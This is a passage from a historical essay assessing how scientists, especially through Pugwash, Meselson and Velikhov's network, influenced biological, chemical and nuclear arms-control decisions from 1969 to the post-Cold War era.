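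After Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser, Meselson ran into Kissinger at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says that Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who was impressed. The Meselson Archive lists a letter from Kissinger thanking him for the book, dated 23 June 1969, nearly four weeks after the government began its review of biological weapons.

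### The 1969 review

The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, requested a review on 30 April 1969. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reproduces his memo, in which he gave growing criticism of the weapons as the reason. Kissinger's staff agreed, and the study began on 28 May.

Most of the criticism concerned chemical weapons. Critics objected to the herbicides and tear gas used in Vietnam and to the death of some 6,000 sheep in Utah in March 1968, after the Army released nerve agent from an aircraft in a test at its Dugway Proving Ground. Both critics and officials spoke of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject, so anger about either kind of weapon endangered both. Laird wanted to separate them. At a staff meeting that summer, summarised in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological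 Weapons Convention*, he said the Pentagon should stop using the combined term.

The staff of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, summarised the case against biological weapons for the interagency group that met on 30 October. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects well or confine them to the target. The weapons would also be useless for retaliation, because the United States might take a long time to notice an attack, and its own germs would then need time to cause illness. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

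The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show how little the Joint Chiefs had to defend. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, wanted to keep a full capability but acknowledged that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. He suggested using a non-lethal agent to capture an island by giving people there a high fever for a week or ten days. When Kissinger asked how an epidemic in Western Europe could be kept out of Eastern Europe, Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared. Kissinger also raised Meselson's argument, asking whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. He may have got this from Meselson, but he could easily have thought of it himself.

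Scientists inside the government had reached the same conclusion. On 22 October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, sent Kissinger the findings of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare and destroying the stockpile.

On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its biological work to defensive research. It would also support the aims of the British draft, and he would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) began with Laird's point that officials would no longer use the combined term "chemical and biological warfare".

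Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his armed forces valued least, but kept chemical weapons for retaliation and went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The weapons he kept had caused most of the protest, so his decision fits an explanation based on military usefulness better than one based on moral pressure. Protest does explain why he looked at the subject in 1969 and why he wanted publicity. The day after he announced the decision, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it.

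Meselson had excellent access, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders, the State Department and the president's own science advisers were all recommending the same policy, so Nixon would probably have adopted it without him. Scientists influenced Nixon's decision mainly as official advisers.

Meselson has a better claim to credit for the decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. Nixon's announcement had left unclear whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper Meselson circulated in January 1970, "What Policy for Toxins?". By his account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins and the State Department wanted to keep none, while Kissinger advised Nixon to give up only those made by living organisms. That February, with Nixon in Florida, Kissinger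 spent an evening telephoning Doty in search of Meselson's paper, and Nixon then gave up all toxins.

Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section had mattered to Nixon. It was about the president's credibility, and it quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. If that is right, Meselson, a biologist, changed Nixon's decision with a political argument taken from a newspaper. The story depends on Meselson's memory, and the interview in which he told it contains errors, such as a reference to Ronald Reagan proposing the ABM Treaty. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the 1969 decision in his memoirs.

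### Why the Convention has no inspectors

The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate biological treaty but changed its position in March 1971. Governments signed the Convention in April 1972. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) points out that the Convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession. But it did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

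Inspection would have been hard. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a government can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it later from a small sample. Moscow's resistance to foreign inspectors, already seen in the test-ban talks, was another obstacle.

Nixon's decision gave the United States much less reason to overcome these difficulties. At the October 1969 meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would be a less acute problem if the United States limited itself to research. Richard Pedersen, also of the State Department, agreed that the United States could then support a treaty for whatever the treaty obtained from other countries. Once it had given up the weapons, the United States would lose nothing by signing even if others cheated, and officials did not think a cheat would gain much. Perry Robinson believes the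 two superpowers accepted the lack of verification for quite different reasons.

The negotiators were already deciding to do without serious verification by February 1971, when 25 specialists met at a Pugwash symposium in Geneva to discuss a system for monitoring microbes. Kaplan wrote in a 1990 letter that the trial inspections had proved "unnecessary for the treaty", which was true at least of getting governments to sign it.

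### The secret Soviet programme

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, promoted the plan to the leadership, apparently in part because military money could rebuild Soviet genetics after decades of political interference. Viktor Zhdanov, the virologist who had proposed the WHO's campaign to eradicate smallpox, chaired the secret council that guided the research.

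In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and considered the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and published the evidence in *Science* in 1994.

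This case is the strongest evidence against the idea that scientists can trust one another where governments cannot. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, also a vice-president of the Academy, had counted the Convention among Pugwash's achievements. The Academy then supplied leading scientists for a programme that violated it. There is no evidence that Millionshchikov knew of the plan. Most Soviet scientists did not know of it, so a Soviet biologist could honestly assure a foreign friend that his country had no such weapons. Those who did know would have risked prison by telling the truth.

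An American could check a Soviet colleague's argument about missile defence by thinking it through, but a claim about what happened in a closed laboratory required more trust, because its reliability depended on what the speaker knew and was free to say. Access to leaders made Soviet scientists useful in arms control, but Ovchinnikov used his to argue for weapons.

Private contacts sometimes produced a warning. At the October 1969 meeting, during a discussion of intelligence on biological weapons, Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, but he did not know whether it was chemical or biological. The warning does not seem to have affected the decision.

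The Soviet leaders may not have trusted the Americans either. The CIA violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of toxins and germs, including 100 grams of anthrax, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They cannot explain the decision to expand it, because that decision came earlier.

Meselson defends unverified treaties with an argument he learned from a Soviet negotiator. When officials are deciding whether to build a banned weapon, someone from the foreign ministry can at least ask what will happen if other countries find out. That may have stopped some governments, but it did not stop the Soviet government.

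Kaplan still opposed formal inspections in August 1990, when the Soviet programme was running. He feared that loopholes would create suspicion, and preferred open publication and exchange visits between scientists. But a defector had described the programme to British intelligence the year before, so American and British officials knew what to look for when they visited several of the sites in January 1991. In a few days they learned more than scientists had in two decades of friendly contact, and they left convinced that their hosts were hiding weapons work.

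Governments began negotiating a verification agreement in 1995, but the United States rejected the result in July 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the Convention is unlikely to be strengthened quickly.

### Chemical weapons and the visits to factories

The 1972 Convention obliged its members to negotiate a similar ban on chemical weapons, and Pugwash set up a new study group to help. The chemical workshops began in Helsinki in April 1974, although British Pugwash dates them from a single conference in 1959. By 1992 the group had held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. Oleg Reutov, an organic chemist, was the first Soviet scientist on its steering committee.

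This time the group made much more use of trial inspections. Its members visited chemical plants in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Companies such as Shell and Bayer cooperated. Managers learned from the visits, and especially from the planning, what a treaty would require of their firms, and the organisers gained experience of inspecting a plant without exposing its commercial secrets. The negotiators in Geneva later encouraged governments to run their own trial inspections, and the study group provided a place to compare the results.

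Another project traced who made and used thiodiglycol around the world, to see which method of checking would best detect its diversion to weapons. Textile firms use the chemical as a solvent, and Iraq had bought it to make mustard gas. Perry Robinson says the study had a concrete influence on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Rotblat had hoped to offer the test-ban negotiators this kind of joint technical work in 1960.

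For years the work produced no treaty. In the April 1982 Pugwash newsletter, Kaplan wrote that an American decision to produce new chemical weapons had pushed a treaty further away than ever. Serious negotiations began in 1984, and by the end officials from the national delegations outnumbered the other participants at the workshops. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, with an international agency in The Hague to inspect military stocks and private factories.

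Verification was easier to achieve for chemical weapons partly because an army needs them in bulk. The United States had about 30,000 tons in 1969, and a government destroying a stockpile of that size would want proof that its rival was doing the same. Soviet leaders also became willing to accept foreign inspectors in the later 1980s. Without that change, practice inspections in Swiss factories would not have produced the chemical weapons treaty.

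Perry Robinson thinks the chemical industry might have joined the negotiations without Pugwash, but more slowly and with more conflict. He took part in the work and had reason to value it, but his claim is modest and the visits make it believable. He goes further on the biological treaty, asking whether it would have come about at all without contacts such as those between Meselson and Kissinger. The 1969 papers suggest it would have, since Britain had already drafted the treaty and almost every American agency wanted to get rid of the weapons.

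## Joint experiments and the Soviet turn of the 1980s

In the second half of the 1980s, a group of American and Soviet physicists tried to make Soviet leaders more willing to admit foreign inspectors. They took instruments to a Soviet nuclear test site and onto a Soviet warship, and invited politicians and reporters to watch.

### Velikhov's network

The Soviet organiser was Evgenii Velikhov, who had succeeded Lev Artsimovich as head of fusion research and Mikhail Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Richard Garwin, who knew him for decades, co-wrote an obituary that traces Velikhov's interest in arms control to Pugwash and SADS. According to Garwin, Velikhov took charge of the Soviet committee that met CISAC, the US National Academy of Sciences' arms control group, in 1982. Von Hippel credits these meetings with helping to persuade the Soviet government to stop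 testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983. That month Moscow also gave the United Nations a draft treaty on such weapons, which drew a good deal on a model that Garwin and another American physicist had written.

President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, in March 1983. Velikhov responded by forming the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. In an open letter, Soviet academicians asked American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a small group working on arms control and chaired by Frank von Hippel, replied directly. It said its view had not changed, and Velikhov invited its leaders to Moscow that November. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old debate with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would make the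 case against missile defence and Americans would take it to Washington.

The committee had almost no direct effect on the American debate, but it had more in Moscow. Von Hippel (2013) recounts in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that in 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. A year later Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst, led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would prepare much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying Star Wars. When the committee published its analysis in 1986, angry citizens wrote in to demand that the government prosecute its members for revealing how the country would defeat the American system.

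In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became party leader three months later, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. Von Hippel says that the Americans had never heard of Gorbachev and could only hope that their Soviet colleagues had influence (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019, *Citizen Scientist*).

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

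On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing, and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed to von Hippel that a private foreign group could verify the halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had a similar idea, but learned that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept it. A colleague of von Hippel's advised Cochran to try the Academy of Sciences instead.

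Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 for three groups that wanted to do the monitoring. An international association of legislators could not proceed unless the United States joined the moratorium, and a seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed permission that the Reagan administration would not give. That left NRDC, which signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy on 28 May. The two organisations would place three seismic stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. The *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (NRDC, 1986) put NRDC's own first-year costs at $2.4 million, which private American foundations largely covered.

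The Americans brought 20 tons of equipment and set up the first station on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the three sites, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, all on granite hills in the steppe. The team began with portable seismometers on the surface. Workers then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep for permanent ones, which would pick up less noise from wind and other disturbances. The permanent instruments would take 250 readings a second, and NRDC expected them to detect explosions of only a few tons at the test site.

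The seismologists wanted so many readings because small explosions are easier to pick out at high frequencies. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev an example that July. In September 1979, a Norwegian station recorded a large earthquake near the Aleutian Islands at the same time as an explosion of about 500 tons at Semipalatinsk, 4,000 kilometres from the station. The earthquake hid the explosion completely at 1.2 to 3.2 cycles a second, but at 3.2 to 5.2 cycles the earthquake's signal had mostly faded and the explosion stood out. Von Hippel described this explosion as chemical in 2013, but he and two colleagues called it nuclear in 2026. One of the first recordings from Karkaralinsk, of an earthquake 626 kilometres away, showed a clear signal up to at least 30 cycles a second.

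High-frequency signals also helped address the old worry that a country could cheat by muffling a test in a large cavity. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the project, report that the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 at low frequencies, compared with the predicted factor of about 200, and by less at high frequencies. A larger Soviet experiment in 1976 weakened the signal by a factor of only about 30.

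Neither government gave the visiting scientists much freedom. The Americans could choose sites near the Soviet test range but could not enter it. In February 1987, the Soviet Union was preparing to resume testing and ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to The Press' *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The stations could therefore help show that the Soviet Union was not testing, but the Americans could not use them to measure the upcoming test.

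In November 1986, the State Department refused to let Soviet seismologists enter Nevada, so they had to choose sites for the monitoring stations from a distance. The administration wanted them to first attend an American test and watch a demonstration of its preferred method for measuring large explosions. NRDC's three stations around the Nevada test site were not running until April 1988.

With no nuclear tests to record, the two teams set off chemical charges of 10 and 20 tons near Semipalatinsk in 1987 and three charges of 10 tons in Nevada the following year. These explosions helped them measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. The measurements mattered because American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. But if waves from Semipalatinsk lose less energy on the way than waves from Nevada, a Soviet explosion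 there will look larger than it is. Several American seismologists had already made this argument, and the new stations could provide measurements to test it.

According to von Hippel, Gorbachev took the project to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, where hard-liners strongly objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities. Gorbachev then suggested to Velikhov that they should not go ahead, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If this is accurate, the scientists' speed prevented Gorbachev from reversing the decision. But the only source is Velikhov, who told von Hippel the story later, and it makes him look very good. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran 2026) also reports that Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend before signing the agreement, so he had not acted entirely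 on his own. The hard-liners' objections, at least, are easy to believe, because the defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed agreements on monitoring tests.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

The second experiment grew out of a mistaken claim about detecting warheads. Soviet leaders wanted the talks on reducing long-range weapons to cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but American negotiators said that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without an intrusive search. In 1987 Valeri Barsukov, the director of a Soviet geochemistry institute, told Velikhov that he could detect a ship's warheads from kilometres away. He said that neutrons from the warheads would make argon in the air radioactive, leaving a detectable trail behind the ship.

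Sagdeev wanted to calculate whether such a faint signal would show up against natural radiation. He recalled to Spencer that Velikhov agreed, but admitted he had been so excited that he had already told Gorbachev. Velikhov's access had let him pass on a bad idea to Gorbachev, who then announced the supposed breakthrough to the world. Some Soviet weapons scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but their letter apparently never reached him.

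Sagdeev and von Hippel started a joint study to correct the error. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) concluded that detectors could find an ordinary unshielded warhead from tens of metres away, not kilometres. Velikhov and Cochran arranged to test this on a real warhead. Yuli Khariton, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, objected strenuously, but Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead.

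On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its 16 launch tubes. American and Soviet teams tried seven kinds of detector, with three members of Congress, several reporters and many KGB officers looking on. Their main results were these:

| Detector | Distance from the warhead or ship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | About 70 centimetres from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
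| Soviet neutron detectors on two helicopters | About 30 and 76 metres from the ship | Found the warhead and the right launcher |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a ship alongside | Close to the cruiser | Detected the ship's slightly radioactive steel but not the warhead |
| Barsukov's institute's gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Detected nothing |

The energies of gamma rays identify the material that emitted them, so the American detector could show that the object was a nuclear weapon rather than some other radioactive object. However, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the detector could have identified the weapon's materials from no more than about 4 metres away.

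The helicopter system detected neutrons, which plutonium-240, an impurity in bomb plutonium, emits as its atoms split on their own. The operators divided the ship into ten zones and counted a detection only if the signal rose well above the normal variation in background radiation. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports the results for the zone that held the missile. From 30 metres, the detector counted 6.9 neutrons a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. From 76 metres, it counted 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7, so even this system was close to its limit at that distance. The Soviet navy had already used the system to inspect American warships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979.

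Both teams agreed that shielding or a nearby nuclear reactor could hide a warhead. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) writes that KGB officers had limited the Americans to ten minutes of recording, but he and Steve Fetter stretched this to 24 by adding what they called setup and calibration periods. They concluded that such readings would not reveal how the warhead worked. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this, and Cochran heard that American weapons scientists had compared the readings with their own designs and deduced the warhead's general type.

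The experiment had little visible effect on policy. When Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Moscow might remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships if the United States did the same, Powell rejected the idea, partly because he thought nobody had found an effective way to verify it. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons did not limit cruise missiles on ships, and the two governments made only a separate political promise to deploy no more than 880 each. In autumn 1991 both withdrew nuclear weapons from their surface ships without verification. The measurements remain a scientific reference. In July 2026 Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* used the *Slava* experiment to explain how one might look for a warhead on a satellite.

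Cochran thought the physics mattered less than the publicity, because politicians who ignored technical papers would pay attention to a demonstration. Velikhov evidently agreed. In 1987 he took members of Congress from the seismic stations to a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose location violated the ABM Treaty. They saw that it was an early-warning radar, poorly suited to the missile-defence role the US government had alleged. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to tear the radar down.

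### The test moratorium

Pugwash's annual report for 1986–87, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987), listed the Soviet moratorium among the initiatives Pugwash had contributed to. Evangelista also argues that scientists and other transnational groups were partly responsible for the moratorium, because the Soviet defence and foreign ministries had not thought of it.

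The scientists are more likely to have helped prolong the moratorium than to have started it, because it began before anyone had arranged to monitor it. It was due to end in December 1985, but Gorbachev extended it four times. In July 1986 Velikhov brought an international group of scientists to Moscow, partly to show the Soviet leadership that the world was paying attention. The seismologists arrived with their first recordings, which showed earthquakes but no tests. Gorbachev told the visitors that his government would decide whether to continue the moratorium and would let them know, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*. The government then continued it to the end of the year.

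Velikhov's choice of audience suggests that he thought foreign support would help Gorbachev defend the moratorium at home. Von Hippel, who lectured Gorbachev on seismology at the meeting, found him reserved, but *Pravda* reported the meeting on its front page the next day. No record shows that the meeting changed Gorbachev's decision, and he had his own reason to continue the moratorium because he still hoped the United States would join. When the Americans carried out another test in February 1987, he gave up that hope and said he was no longer bound by the moratorium. Soviet testing resumed that month despite the scientists' efforts.

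There is better evidence that the project affected Congress. NRDC reported that several moderate members, including Les Aspin, saw the stations as a possible sign of a major change in Soviet attitudes. On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans reached Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted for the first time to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn. Congress did not force a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and when the case for developing new warheads was much weaker. The seismic project probably strengthened the campaign for a halt, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to a law passed six years later.

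### Inspection and the 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated more than 2,600 land-based missiles and let each country send inspectors to the other's missile sites. Soviet governments had resisted that kind of access for decades. Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that the seismic project probably had more political impact than the moratorium, because it vividly demonstrated, before the treaty, that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its soil.

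This is good evidence that the project made the Soviet offer more believable in Washington, but not that it made Soviet leaders willing to offer inspections. Gorbachev was already promoting *glasnost*, or openness, and allowed the stations because they suited that policy. The stations were also much less intrusive than the treaty, since the Americans stayed outside the test range and had to switch off their instruments when the Soviet Union wanted to test.

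The scientists may still have made it easier for Gorbachev to accept inspections of missile bases. Hard-liners had objected to foreigners near a nuclear site, and after July 1986 he could point to foreigners who had visited one without doing any obvious harm. To know whether he used this argument, historians would need records of what Soviet leaders told each other about the inspections.

### Untying missiles from Star Wars

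At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years, which would have restricted Star Wars, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev had made every reduction part of one package, so the summit produced no agreement.

Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, had argued since 1985 that Moscow should accept arms reductions and announce that it would withdraw from them if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev allowed to return from internal exile in December 1986, had reached a similar view. On 11 February 1987 Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov in his Moscow apartment, where the KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. A few days later, at a forum organised by Velikhov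 and von Hippel, Sakharov argued publicly that Star Wars would never work well enough to matter and that the Soviet Union should stop tying reductions to it. Von Hippel presented this recommendation to Gorbachev in the Kremlin.

The Politburo met on 26 February and decided to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev explained the decision in his book *Perestroika*, published later that year. In a passage quoted in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017), he wrote that his discussions at the forum had made a great impression on him, and that after he reported on the forum to his colleagues, they decided to "separate the problem of medium-range missiles in Europe from the other issues".

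This is the strongest testimony from any Soviet leader that a meeting of scientists influenced a particular decision, and Gorbachev gave it within the year. But he was writing for a worldwide audience, and he had good reason to present a concession as a response to the world's thinkers rather than to Reagan. He credited the whole forum, which also included doctors, business people, writers and actors, and he did not mention Sakharov or Pugwash in the passage. His adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev had also argued passionately for the same step in a memo sent to him the day before the Politburo met, mainly on the basis of public opinion in Europe and the United States.

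The decision was also narrower than Sakharov's proposal. Sakharov wanted to separate reductions in long-range weapons from Star Wars, but the Politburo did this only for medium-range missiles. In September 1987 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still told the United Nations that halving long-range weapons depended on preserving the ABM Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists nevertheless claimed that month's Soviet statements as a success for Stone's approach. The claim was partly fair, because Moscow no longer demanded a new American promise about Star Wars before discussing reductions, but the federation could not show that Soviet officials had got the idea from Stone.

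Velikhov's committee probably mattered more than the forum, because it had given Gorbachev a reason to fear Star Wars less. He later said that a system to defeat it would cost about a tenth of what the Americans spent. A leader who believed this could risk signing a treaty without limits on missile defence. The advice came from Soviet scientists, but Garwin had helped them understand the weaknesses of the American designs.

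Pugwash itself has a better claim to have influenced Soviet policy on conventional forces. In the mid-1980s one of its working groups developed the idea of "non-offensive defence", under which armies would keep weapons that could stop an invasion but give up tanks and other weapons needed to launch one. Three Western European supporters explained the idea at the 1987 forum. That October they and von Hippel wrote to Gorbachev to propose equal, lower limits on such offensive weapons in Europe. He replied that this was "very close to our understanding of the problem", and in December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. But Kokoshin had taken part in the Pugwash discussions and already supported the idea in Moscow, and von Hippel suspects that Kokoshin suggested the idea for the letter. Gorbachev's reply shows that he shared the scientists' view, but he could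 have got it from his own advisers before the scientists wrote to him.

### Rival explanations

Supporters of Reagan's policy see the February decision as a victory for American firmness, because Reagan refused to trade away Star Wars and Gorbachev eventually accepted the missile treaty anyway. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, explains that he always felt the programme had helped to end the Cold War. Reagan's refusal left Gorbachev with a choice between giving way and having no treaty, but it does not explain why he gave way in February 1987 and not at Reykjavik four months earlier, when Reagan's position was the same.

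A change in Congress may help explain the timing. The Democrats took control of the Senate in January 1987, and Congress was increasingly unwilling to fund Star Wars beyond research or to let the administration reinterpret the ABM Treaty. Von Hippel himself thinks this made the programme look less threatening. American critics such as Garwin had encouraged Congress's scepticism, so scientists may have influenced Gorbachev partly through the US budget, without any contact with Moscow.

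Economic pressure gave Gorbachev a reason to want a cheaper arms policy, and he learned from the committee's advice about countermeasures how to save money safely. It is therefore difficult to separate the scientists' influence from that of cost.

Gorbachev's own beliefs may matter most. The historian Vladislav Zubok argues that Gorbachev found nuclear weapons morally repugnant and had little interest in how they worked. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok cites a minister who remembered Gorbachev paying no attention to the technical details at a 1987 meeting about how to respond to Star Wars. If Zubok is right, the scientists did not have to persuade Gorbachev that the arms race was dangerous, and few of their calculations could have changed his mind. The KGB transcript of the conversation with Sakharov is weak evidence that Gorbachev did take some interest in technical details. Somebody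 underlined facts about the two countries' warheads, and von Hippel thinks it was Gorbachev, preparing for arguments with his colleagues, although the KGB may have marked them for him.

A leader who disliked nuclear weapons but did not mind technical detail would have needed someone he trusted to tell him which concessions were safe. Velikhov could do this, and he could also produce foreign scientists, seismograms and front-page stories when Gorbachev needed support. On this reading, the scientists did play a real part in the policy, mostly by helping Gorbachev carry out what he already wanted to do. This also explains why so much depended on Gorbachev. Velikhov's predecessor Millionshchikov held the same post in the Academy under Brezhnev, but no American seismologist set up a station in Kazakhstan during that time.

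## Pugwash after the Cold War: the organisation's own record

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, ending the rivalry that had given Pugwash its purpose. Pugwash carried on, but governments have kept most of their files from after 1991 closed, so anyone judging its later work depends heavily on its own reports. For meetings that outsiders also covered, these reports are usually accurate about the place, the date and the rough number of participants. They rarely record who said what, because Pugwash has a rule against attributing remarks. The organisers write the reports themselves and want to hold more meetings, so they have a reason to present past ones favourably.

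### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

On 13 October 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee divided the Peace Prize equally between Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat. The committee's *Press release* (1995) praised their efforts to reduce the part nuclear arms play in international politics and eventually to eliminate them. In December the committee's chairman, Sejersted, said in *Award ceremony speech* that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention. He offered no evidence, so the prize shows how highly the committee thought of Pugwash but does not strengthen the case that Pugwash influenced those treaties.

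The committee also had a topical reason for its choice. France had resumed nuclear testing in the South Pacific that year, and China was testing too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995), Sejersted told reporters that the prize was partly "a sort of protest" against testing. The Moscow Times reported that he addressed the French specifically, whose government praised the award and ignored the criticism. Rotblat called the French tests "an outrage" in The Independent. The protest helps explain why the committee picked an organisation that, as Evangelista and colleagues recall, was not widely known.

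American conservatives revived the charge that Pugwash had served Moscow. Phyllis Schlafly, a veteran anti-communist campaigner, called it "long-moribund" in a November 1995 article, *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, although it had held a conference in Hiroshima that July. Eric Breindel of the *New York Post* wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995) that Pugwash met in Warsaw in 1982, soon after Poland's government had imposed martial law and banned the Solidarity trade union. He said Pugwash's governing body refused to move the meeting or dissociate itself from the repression. This criticism is better than most because the governing body included Westerners who were under no orders from Moscow. Breindel also objected that Pugwash had condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, but the UN Security Council had condemned it too, with the United States voting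 in favour.

Rotblat was 86 and had been president of Pugwash since 1988. Around the time of the prize, he acknowledged to an interviewer that Pugwash usually had little to show for its work. "We seem to talk and that's the end of it", he said, adding that any real effect might take years to appear. He remained president until 1997 and served on the Canberra Commission, an international panel on eliminating nuclear weapons. In 2004 he and Mikhail Gorbachev launched a British programme to teach the public about weapons of mass destruction. He died in August 2005, aged 96.

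### New disputes and new guests

Pugwash began to widen its agenda before the Cold War ended. In a 1988 declaration issued at Dagomys, on the Black Sea, it asked scientists to concern themselves with poverty and environmental damage as well as war. It later took up regional conflicts, especially those involving countries that had nuclear weapons or might acquire them. Pugwash's *Biennial Report on Activities 2013-2014* described helping to resolve conflicts as part of the organisation's adaptation to the post-Cold War world.

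This work required people other than scientists. A seismologist could tell a test-ban negotiator whether a station would detect an explosion, but no scientific finding could settle who should govern Kashmir. Pugwash therefore invited politicians, retired officials and members of armed movements. Scientists still ran the organisation and supplied most of the expertise at its meetings on weapons.

### Kashmir

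India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and the Line of Control separates the parts they hold. Pugwash held a workshop on the dispute in Nepal from 11 to 14 December 2004, with more than 50 participants. According to Pugwash's *Kathmandu workshop on Jammu and Kashmir and the India-Pakistan Dialogue* (2004), politicians and campaigners from both sides of the line had not been able to meet like this for decades. Nobody attended from Gilgit and Skardu, in the north of the Pakistani-held part.

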